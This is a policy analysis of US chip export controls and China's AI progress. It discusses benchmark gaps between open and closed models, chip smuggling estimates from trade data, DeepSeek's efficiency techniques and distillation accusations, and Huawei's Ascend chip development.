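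Other tests show a wider gap. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight models have lagged closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. On Epoch's separate cybersecurity index, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. Barry calculated this lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* by finding when closed models had reached GLM-5.3's level.

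Public tests probably make trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and published questions can also end up in training data by accident. *How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models lagged closed ones by four to six months when the questions were public and by eight to ten months when they were secret. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts the American lead at six to nine months.

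In late 2026, the gap between open and closed models matches the gap between China and the United States fairly well, though not exactly, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further behind than Kimi.

These figures cover only models that the public can use. The leading American companies have stronger unreleased models, and Raschka points out that developers may have reached a given score in private before any public model did. The true gap is therefore larger than three months, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

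### Why fewer chips have not meant much weaker models

The world's AI computing power doubles about every seven months (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). At that rate, a sevenfold gap equals about 20 months of growth. If model quality depended only on a country's total computing power, Chinese models would be that far behind, roughly twice the longest lag any of the tests found.

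A country's total computing power is a poor guide to how much goes into any one model. Several American companies divide the country's chips between them, and each uses many of its chips to serve customers. The total still matters, because a country can have an excellent model but too few chips to let everyone use it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to catch up with American ones that year while the United States kept a large advantage in total computing power, and argued that this advantage could still greatly benefit the American economy.

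Chinese companies have partly avoided that problem by giving their models away. Bresnick (2026) observes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that these models can spread by running on American chips and cloud services. A company such as Moonshot can therefore win users abroad without supplying the chips to serve them, which presumably leaves it more chips for training.

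Chinese developers also get more out of each chip. Chan describes models that use only a small part of their network for each piece of text, and others that store numbers in as few as four bits. DeepSeek is the best-known company to have used these methods, but Alibaba and Moonshot have used them too.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on large numbers of answers from a stronger one, also helps Chinese developers keep up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all documented distillation campaigns, and Anthropic attributed some to DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese researchers have made real advances of their own. Distillation helps a follower stay close much more than it helps anyone get ahead, because it needs a stronger model to copy. If American developers paused, Chinese developers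 would lose part of what keeps them close.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Some of the computing power behind Chinese models comes from American chips and does not appear in China's totals. Nanos and colleagues at the research company SemiAnalysis say that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China despite the restrictions. That is almost nine times the power of the servers now running at Horinger. If the smuggled chips delivered only as much computing per watt as Huawei's, they would equal about 700,000 H100s, slightly less than China's official national total in mid-2025. They probably deliver more, because Nvidia's chips are more efficient.

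The public evidence from Nanos and colleagues is a mismatch in trade statistics. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them, so a server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as Taiwanese in China's data and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. Many of these are ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which Nanos and colleagues think only AI hardware could explain. The average price jumped in 2026, and they put the value visible in public records that year at $11 billion or more.

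The $11 billion would account for only about 0.4 of the 1.5 gigawatts, assuming it was spent on servers with eight of Nvidia's recent chips each. At $400,000 per server, it would buy about 27,500 of them, each drawing roughly 14 kilowatts. The rest must come from earlier years and other routes. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source is re-exports from the United States, but they share the details only with paying subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily check them. A high price means that a shipment probably contained AI chips, but it does not prove that the shipment was illegal.

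Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reached a smaller figure for Epoch AI with a similar method. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference of about $3 billion is compatible with the larger claim because it covers only one route and the period before prices jumped in 2026. But both estimates depend on mismatched customs records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a count of chips in Chinese data centers would be.

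Huawei also obtained parts that the controls were meant to keep from it. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. Every Ascend 910B and 910C that the US government and outside analysts had taken apart contained TSMC silicon. Some of the supposedly Chinese computing power at Horinger may therefore come from silicon made in Taiwan.

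These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice that was mostly legal until the November 2026 rule. The size of this business is very uncertain. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without something like a requirement for data centers to identify their customers. But the reaction to the new rule suggests that the business was large. Press reports cited by Nanos and colleagues describe data-center operators with Chinese tenants trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and Dell and Supermicro telling customers in Southeast Asia that they cannot ship servers already on order.

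### Would China have kept up without the controls?

The policy analyst Gregory Allen argues that without the controls, Chinese companies might have built the world's first cluster of a million AI chips. In that case, China would have taken the lead that the United States now holds with Colossus 2, a cluster with the computing power of more than a million H100s.

China had the power and the builders, but it lacked chips. Chan reports that it added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 and, over four years, as much as the entire American grid has. At Horinger, workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimates that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100,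 so three million would have the computing power of 37 sites the size of Horinger, or between two and three the size of Colossus 2.

Chan blames the shortage of computing power at Chinese companies on limited capital as well as on the controls, especially for start-ups. Epoch estimates that Horinger has cost $6.4 billion so far. At the same cost per unit of computing power, a Chinese data center as powerful as Colossus 2 would cost about $90 billion, far more than Alibaba's three-year budget. But the controls are partly to blame for that price because they leave Chinese companies with less efficient chips, so the shortage can't be divided neatly between the controls and a lack of capital.

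The Chinese government could have found the money, but it might not have wanted to. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers care more about using AI in factories, hospitals and robots than about reaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A government with those priorities could have bought millions of Nvidia chips without putting a million of them in one place. This seems a bigger problem for Allen's argument than the cost.

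Energy is a much weaker alternative explanation for the gap, since China's advantage in energy should have narrowed it. Software explains more. Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them. The controls did not cause these problems, but a company that could buy Nvidia's chips freely would not have to put up with them.

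The controls were enforced late. Nvidia sold the slightly weakened H800 to China for about a year, Huawei had chips made by TSMC through Sophgo, and China could still rent chips for four years. These gaps help explain why Chinese models stayed close, and they make it harder to credit the controls with whatever lead the US had in the early years. The record since 2022 shows only the effect of controls with these gaps, so strict enforcement might have had a larger effect.

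Miller proposes judging the controls by three measures in *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI* (2025): China's ability to make chips, the sophistication of its AI models, and its share of the market for AI infrastructure. Evidence from 2026 shows different results for each. The controls have had a strong effect on chipmaking. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, and conclude that the controls restrict Huawei's most important ways of expanding (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026). In infrastructure, American chips are common enough abroad that Chinese models run on them. The effect is hardest to see in models, which matter most to the argument that a lead allows caution.

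### How large an effect the evidence supports

Comparing data centers' electrical capacity with their computing power gives a rough idea of how much computing power the controls have kept from China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts of data-center capacity in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of about 2.3. The US lead in AI computing power is larger, at about seven to one. If Chinese companies had been free to fill their data centers with the same mix of chips as American ones, that lead might have been closer to 2.3 to one. The remaining factor of three equals about 11 months of growth in AI computing power at the world rate.

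This calculation could be wrong in either direction. The power figures include data centers that do no AI work, and published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15. Chinese companies with less money might have filled their buildings with cheaper equipment anyway, in which case the controls had less effect than calculated. But the effect would be larger if those companies would have built many more data centers with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, as they might have. The true gap is also probably less than sevenfold because of smuggled chips. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain unless the controls caused a substantial part of it.

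For models, the best direct evidence is SemiAnalysis's claim that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. One would expect such a delay if the controls worked, though this concerns only one company. Unless China would otherwise be ahead, the controls cannot have added more than the whole gap, which is between three and ten months among public models. Some of that gap would exist anyway, because American companies have far more money and, as Wang notes, attract many of the best engineers, including Chinese ones. The evidence best fits an effect of a few months, but the effect could be close to zero or most of a year. It could be larger still if Allen is right that China might have built the largest cluster first without the controls.

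A lead of a few months leaves little time for extra safety research. It also keeps China close behind, which *Safety Not Guaranteed* identified as a dangerous position for a laggard.

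## Did DeepSeek's 2025 releases show that scarcity breeds efficiency?

The best-known argument that the chip controls backfired is based on two models from DeepSeek, a small Chinese company. DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 trained further to work through problems step by step before answering. Both performed nearly as well as the best American models of some months earlier, and DeepSeek said training V3 cost less than $6 million. A week after R1 came out, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Nvidia's shares fell about 17% in a day, reducing the company's value by more than $600 billion.

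Investors presumably reasoned that if a good model needed so few chips, Nvidia would sell fewer of them. The same reasoning called the controls into question, because American officials had assumed that the United States led in AI partly because its companies could buy the most computing power. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* describes how R1 put that assumption in doubt. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call". Some commentators went further and argued that the controls had made DeepSeek efficient.

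### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia sold to China until October 2023. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days with every chip running. More than 95% of that time was spent on pre-training, in which the model learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million.

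The company said this figure left out its earlier research and its experiments with designs and data. It also left out salaries and the price of the chips. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers, according to Gregory Allen's CSIS paper *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

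V3's $6 million covered one training run, but it was usually compared with the billions that American companies spend on all their research. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a better comparison in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, where he wrote that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model from earlier in 2024, had cost "a few $10M's".

V3's cost is believable for a model of its design. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3, a thirtieth of a run of 10^26. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. It concluded that V3 followed the known relationship between a model's size and its training cost. However, these formulas don't predict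 how good a model will be, and V3 was surprisingly good for its cost.

### How V3 saved computing power

V3's largest saving comes from a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary network uses every parameter to process every token. In most of its layers, V3 has 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks the eight that best suit each token. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, about 6%, for each token. An ordinary network of the same size would need about 18 times as much calculation, but it would probably also be a better model, so the real saving is smaller.

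The design fails if the router keeps picking the same few experts, because the chips holding them get overloaded while others wait. Earlier developers discouraged this with a penalty during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek's software instead adjusts the router after each training step, making overloaded experts less likely to be picked and underused ones more likely. The controls did not prompt the basic design. Google researchers had published GShard, a model of this type, before the controls existed, and any developer would want the saving.

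V3 also saves memory. A model uses the earlier text as it writes, and to avoid recalculating everything, it stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token. With long texts, this store can fill much of a chip's memory. V3 instead keeps one much shorter list per token and reconstructs the two lists from it. This shrinks the store by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), so a chip can serve more users at once or handle longer texts. The H800 has as much memory as the H100, so DeepSeek was working around an ordinary limit that American companies also face.

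V3's engineers also did most of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which doubles the chip's theoretical speed and saves memory. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so when numbers share a scale, one unusually large number makes the others less precise. The engineers therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, which limited the loss of precision to the large number's own group. They also moved running totals into a more precise format at short intervals and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. In trials on two smaller models, the error measured during training stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. An H100 gains as much from this method as an H800.

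The controls had slowed the links between chips, and DeepSeek had to work around those slower links. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that links inside an H800 machine run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, "for regulatory compliance". During training, DeepSeek therefore avoided tensor parallelism, a common method that splits a single multiplication across several chips and needs very fast links.

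V3's mixture-of-experts design increased the traffic between chips, because the experts sit on different chips and each token's data has to travel to them and back. Without a fix, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, runs two batches of work together, so that the chips can process one while the other's data is in transit. The engineers also reserved part of each chip to manage the traffic and sent each token to at most four machines.

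DualPipe was a less direct response to the controls than DeepSeek's decision to avoid tensor parallelism. It mainly lets chips keep computing while data moves between machines, and that data travels over a separate network that the H800's limits did not affect. DeepSeek also found DualPipe useful where communication was light, so a company with H100s could have benefited too.

As the analyst Ben Thompson pointed out, these workarounds are good evidence that DeepSeek really used H800s, because a company with only H100s would have had little reason to develop them. They don't show what other chips DeepSeek owned, and some Chinese media reported that it trained R1 on banned H100s. The workarounds also mostly recovered performance lost to the controls, so DeepSeek was no better off than it would have been with H100s.

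### The argument from scarcity

The law professor Angela Zhang called China's gains in efficiency "a direct response" to the export restrictions. Economists call this induced innovation: when something becomes scarce, people have more reason to invent ways of using less of it. To show that the controls defeat themselves, the argument needs three premises:

1. A shortage of chips makes efficiency more valuable, so Chinese developers find savings that they would otherwise have missed.
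2. The savings give them a lasting advantage over developers with more chips.
3. The advantage is large enough to make up for the missing chips.

The first premise is partly true. Even CSIS, which defends the controls, accepts that Chinese companies concentrated on efficiency gains suited to the H800. But efficiency was improving quickly everywhere. Epoch AI estimated that each year better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third of the previous year's level, and Amodei guessed a quarter.

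Amodei used this trend to estimate what V3 should have cost. A year of ordinary progress would make a model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet three to four times cheaper to train. He judged V3 worse than the American models by roughly another factor of two, so he would have expected it to be about eight times cheaper than Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only about five times cheaper. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and had already called for stricter controls, and outsiders cannot check what Sonnet cost. The conclusion also depends on the assumed trend. With Epoch's figure, V3 should have been about six times cheaper, which is close to the actual result. In 2020 Amodei's own team had estimated yearly progress at only 1.68 times, and at that rate V3 would have been considerably cheaper than expected.

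DeepSeek's history is another reason for its efficiency. Its parent company, High-Flyer, is a hedge fund that uses AI to trade, in a business where tiny delays cost money. High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls, when only four other Chinese companies had as many. A company with that experience would probably have tried to become more efficient whatever the United States did.

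DeepSeek was also not very short of good chips. CSIS reports that the officials who wrote the 2022 rule expected Nvidia to need years to design a new chip for China, and thought Chinese buyers would meanwhile have to use the V100, a 2017 chip. Instead, Nvidia blew tiny electrical fuses on its A100s to slow their links to other chips, and made small changes to the H100 to produce the H800. Officials knew by December 2022 that the rule was not working, but they did not change it until October 2023. V3 is weak evidence about the effects of severe scarcity, because a talented team built it with fast chips it could buy legally.

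The second premise is harder to defend, because DeepSeek published its methods in detail and American companies quickly began to use them. If a company with seven times as many chips adopts the same methods, it still has seven times as much effective computing power. Amodei adds that companies put such savings into training better models, so those with the most chips gain the most in absolute terms. DeepSeek's methods for coping with slow links are an exception, because they help owners of H800s more than owners of H100s, but they can at most make up for the H800's slower links.

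DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not seem to accept the third premise. In July 2024 he said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had an interest in seeing the bans lifted, but DeepSeek's difficulties after R1 fit his complaint. The company suffered widespread outages and stopped accepting new users for a time. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it more likely that DeepSeek lacked the chips to serve everyone. Lennart Heim stressed in RAND's 2025 commentary on the narrowing gap that computing power lets a company serve many users.

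### Learning from American models

American officials have offered a less flattering explanation for Chinese progress, which is that Chinese companies trained their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service for programmers in 2024. DeepSeek's early models also often introduced themselves as ChatGPT. CSIS treats this as quite strong evidence of distillation, but a model could also pick up this habit from the many ChatGPT conversations that people have posted online.

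The accusations became more specific in 2026. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, as Lawfare and Just Security report. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The agencies described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They also called V3's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data taken from American models.

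China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. American companies do use it, mostly to make smaller versions of their own models, but the American complaint is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service.

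The case that DeepSeek trained the original V3 and R1 with help from distillation of American models is weaker than a US advisory suggests. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that, according to the agencies, DeepSeek's campaign helped train both models, and it lists the American models targeted. Most of them, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after R1, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. Only some variants of GPT-4 on the list were available early enough.

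The amount of data also limits what distillation can explain. If each of the 16 million exchanges yielded 10,000 tokens, which is a generous guess, the three companies would have collected 160 billion tokens between them, about 1% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. That much data could teach a model a good deal about reasoning or programming, so distillation may help explain why DeepSeek's models are so capable. But the data could not replace pre-training, which took nearly all of V3's chip time, so distillation does little to explain why a model of V3's size took so few GPU-hours to train.

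Distillation may matter more for more recent Chinese models. The agencies accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 is an earlier version of the model that led the open-weight rankings in December 2026. The agencies also say that MiniMax switched its queries to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. SecureWorld notes that the agencies gave no independent accounting of DeepSeek's costs and no direct evidence for their claim that the Chinese government likely knew about the campaigns.

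Distillation can be a response to scarcity, because it gives a developer some of the benefit of computing it could not do itself. But American companies can make distillation harder. In an April 2026 White House memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

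### Whether the advantage lasted

DeepSeek's account of its next major model suggests that scarcity did not give the company a lasting advantage. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the model matched GPT-5 on reasoning tests after the company increased its computing budget. The paper also acknowledges that the model knew less about the world than its best rivals "due to fewer total training FLOPs" (less computation in training), which DeepSeek planned to fix with more computing power. The model also had to write longer answers than Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to reach the same quality, so it was less efficient on that measure.

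DeepSeek used more computing power for V4, which it previewed in the spring of 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, its pre-training took about 10^25 operations, three times as many as V3's. If the world's AI computing power doubled every seven months, it grew about fivefold in the roughly 16 months between the two models. The comparison leaves out later stages of training, which take more computing power than they used to, but it suggests that DeepSeek was not keeping pace with global growth in computing power.

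DeepSeek continued to reduce the computation and memory its models need. On a text of a million tokens, V4 needs only 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for the earlier text. It does this mainly by compressing that text further and, in some layers, consulting only the parts that seem relevant. Long documents require a lot of computation and memory for every developer, so American companies would want these savings too. DeepSeek also uses methods developed elsewhere. It trained V4 with Muon, which researchers outside the company published in 2024.

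V4 still trailed the American models. DeepSeek's engineers judged its reasoning to be three to six months behind. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from a testing centre in the US Commerce Department, put the model about eight months behind overall. V4 matched two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek had chosen, but on the centre's own tests, some of them secret, it performed like GPT-5, then eight months old. In January 2025 Amodei had placed V3 seven to ten months behind, so by his estimate and the centre's, DeepSeek had gained little or no ground.

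Its cost advantage was also modest. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average. V4 did better in 2026, when it was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven tests. The results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

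The Commerce Department also enforces the chip controls, and its secretary presented the 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates", so it has a stake in how DeepSeek looks. But the V4 results favour DeepSeek on cost, which makes it harder to dismiss the tests as propaganda. Both comparisons rely on the prices developers charge, which can be above or below their costs, so the comparisons are only a rough guide to efficiency.

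DeepSeek has therefore stayed about the same distance behind rivals that have far more chips. Better methods must explain part of this, and distillation probably explains some too. The controls probably affected which savings DeepSeek looked for first, but there is little sign that they made it more efficient overall than it would have been with better chips.

Savings in computing shorten the American lead even when both countries benefit equally. Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. At that rate, China would reach the present American level in about ten months, instead of the 20 it would take through growth in computing power alone. The United States would still have seven times as much computing power, but its lead in time would be halved. This would happen even if Chinese engineers were no more inventive than American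 ones, as long as new methods reached both countries at about the same time.

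## Did the sanctions on Huawei create a stronger Chinese chip industry?

While DeepSeek learned to do more with the chips it had, Huawei set out to replace American chips. Huawei makes phones and telecommunications equipment, has been under US sanctions since 2019, and is now China's leading designer of AI chips. Critics often cite its recovery as proof that the controls backfired. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes the usual argument that Chinese companies have a reason to build up domestic suppliers when they cannot count on American ones. Those suppliers, it argues, then gain customers they could not have won in open competition.

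### From the Entity List to the Mate 60 Pro

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 for violating US sanctions on Iran (Crosignani, Han et al., 2024, *Securing Technological Leadership?*). Google had to stop providing services for new Huawei phones, and Huawei developed its own operating system. But TSMC kept making Huawei's processors, because the rules then covered foreign-made goods mainly when American parts made up more than a quarter of their value.

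BIS closed that route in two steps. In May 2020 it extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foundries made with American tools to Huawei's designs, and in August it expanded the rule to cover almost any chip Huawei might buy. TSMC, which had earned 14% of its 2019 revenue from Huawei, stopped deliveries in September. Huawei, which had sold more smartphones than any other company that spring, ran down its stock of processors and sold its cheaper brand, Honor. Revenue from its consumer business fell by almost half in 2021.

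On 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with 5G speeds and a Huawei-designed processor. The research company TechInsights took one apart and found that SMIC, China's largest foundry, had made the processor with a 7-nanometer process.

SMIC itself had been on the Entity List since December 2020. The listing, as quoted by Crosignani and colleagues, set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometers or below. Few machines fit that description, because the same equipment also makes older kinds of chip, so SMIC could keep buying much of what it needed. TechInsights had already found a simpler 7-nanometer SMIC chip, used for mining bitcoin, that had been on sale since 2021. SMIC therefore had the basic technique before the October 2022 controls.

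### Printing a 7-nanometer chip without EUV

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Chemicals then etch the pattern into the layer below. The lines blur if they are too close together for the wavelength of the light. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometer light and can print lines about 80 nanometers apart in one exposure, but the finest wires in a 7-nanometer chip are about 40 nanometers apart. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nanometers, can print these wires in one exposure. SMIC ordered an EUV machine, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, has withheld the export licence since 2019.

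A factory can get around the limit by printing and etching every second line, coating the wafer again, and printing the missing lines in the gaps. It can also print one set of lines, cover their sides with a thin film, and dissolve the lines. This leaves two thin walls where each line stood, or four if the factory repeats the process.

Each extra pass takes up machine time, so a factory makes fewer wafers with the same equipment. The new pattern also has to line up with the old one to within a few nanometers, and errors accumulate with each step. If 30 extra steps each ruined 1% of the chips, the factory would lose about a quarter of its output. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for its most advanced processes, and that its yield, the share of chips that work, was less than a third of TSMC's.

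TSMC had already used DUV machines to make its first 7-nanometer chips in 2018, and some of SMIC's senior engineers had worked at TSMC. "7-nanometer" is the name of a manufacturing generation, not a measurement of any part of the chip. Smaller numbers mean more transistors in the same area, which generally makes a chip faster or cuts its power use. Huawei had sold phones with 7-nanometer TSMC chips in 2018 and 5-nanometer ones in 2020, so the Mate 60 Pro's processor, which seemed to defeat the sanctions, was a generation behind the one Huawei had lost because of them. Apple moved to 3-nanometer chips a few weeks after the Mate 60 Pro went on sale. By December 2025, TechInsights had found a chip made with a better SMIC process in a newer Huawei phone, but that process still packed transistors less densely than TSMC's 5-nanometer process of 2020.

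A Chinese EUV machine would be the real way past this limit. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen, including former ASML employees, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to go from its first prototype to commercial production. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists stopping China from developing its own advanced chipmaking equipment among the aims of the 2022 controls. Reuters described the project as a six-year effort, so it probably began around 2019, which fits the idea that denying China the technology provoked it. Chinese institutes had already been studying EUV light for years, though with much less urgency.

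### Where the Ascend chips came from

According to ITIF, Huawei's first important AI chip, the Ascend 910, was made by TSMC in 2019. Huawei moved production to mainland factories after the sanctions, and by 2022 it was making an improved version there, the 910B. But Huawei was still using TSMC dies (pieces of silicon), bought through Sophgo, in both the 910B and the later 910C. Gregory Allen's CSIS paper on DeepSeek and Huawei reported that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Each 910C uses two, so that was enough for about a million chips before losses in assembly. Much of China's apparent self-reliance therefore depended on TSMC dies that Huawei obtained because the controls were poorly enforced.

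Memory was the next obstacle. A 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM from Samsung before the US banned exports of it to China in December 2024. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips, could produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs.

Huawei's Ascend 950, which arrived in 2026, uses HBM that Huawei designed itself. Its published speed is about a quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000. The 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, so by this measure the new chip is weaker than the old one. One reason may be that Huawei had to make the dies in China. Unlike the 910C, the 950 handles the low-precision numbers that DeepSeek's models use, so it may still be the better chip for those models.

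Huawei's chip quality remains a problem. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that only a fraction of the 950's dies and memory stacks meet the intended specification. To use the imperfect parts, Huawei sells the 950 in many versions, pairing weaker memory with weaker processors.

The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Output has grown since but is still small. The 25-fold gap that Somala and Bye estimated between Huawei and Nvidia exists because Huawei makes fewer chips and each is less powerful. Huawei plans to make each chip more powerful and link far more of them into single systems. Somala and Bye expect this to help a great deal, but think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

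### Serving DeepSeek's models, and perhaps training them

Running a finished model, known as inference, is easier on new hardware than training one. A faulty chip delays a few users' answers during inference, but it can interrupt a weeks-long training run on thousands of chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with help from Huawei's engineers, and had failed. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. Training on Ascend chips was possible by then, since Huawei had trained its own large model, Pangu, on about 6,000 of them, but none of the leading Chinese models came from Huawei.

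DeepSeek now serves customers on Huawei's chips. On 1 December 2026 it released the software that runs its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives DeepSeek's figures for a two-hour period. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, answers typically began after 277 milliseconds, and each user received about 138 tokens per second. That is fast enough for almost any use, but DeepSeek chose which two hours to publish, and the chips did less work than the length of the requests suggests because most of the text was already stored from earlier requests. The same software also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek has not committed to Huawei alone.

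The software may matter more than the speed. Most AI tools are written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and every company that bought Ascends had to adapt its own tools. Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, a report in the state-run Global Times, points out that others can now use DeepSeek's work for free. Shan and Patel explain that Huawei and DeepSeek need each other because Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove its chips and DeepSeek cannot buy enough computing power elsewhere. They already consider Huawei's software mature, a much more favorable view than Epoch AI's, and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. This is probably the best evidence for the backfire argument, because with unlimited Nvidia chips DeepSeek would have had little reason to spend its engineers' time on Huawei's software.

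DeepSeek reportedly intends to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). It also plans a data center in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of the chips, according to people familiar with the project cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). By peak speed, 160,000 of them would equal about 81,000 H100s, as much as Huawei's Horinger campus has now. If V5 comes out on time and performs near the frontier, it will be hard to argue that Chinese chips are good only for inference.

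Huawei also serves customers outside China, who have been able to rent Ascend 950s since 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). But Huawei could win that market without having the better chip, because the US restricts Nvidia's sales there and the Chinese government discourages companies from buying its chips.

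### What China was doing before the sanctions

China wanted its own chips long before BIS listed Huawei. A roadmap published with its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015 set targets for replacing foreign technology. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites the roadmap to argue that reducing dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment was official policy before April 2018, when Washington barred sales of American chips to the telecommunications firm ZTE. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, also from CSIS, concludes that the controls made that effort more unified, urgent and ambitious.

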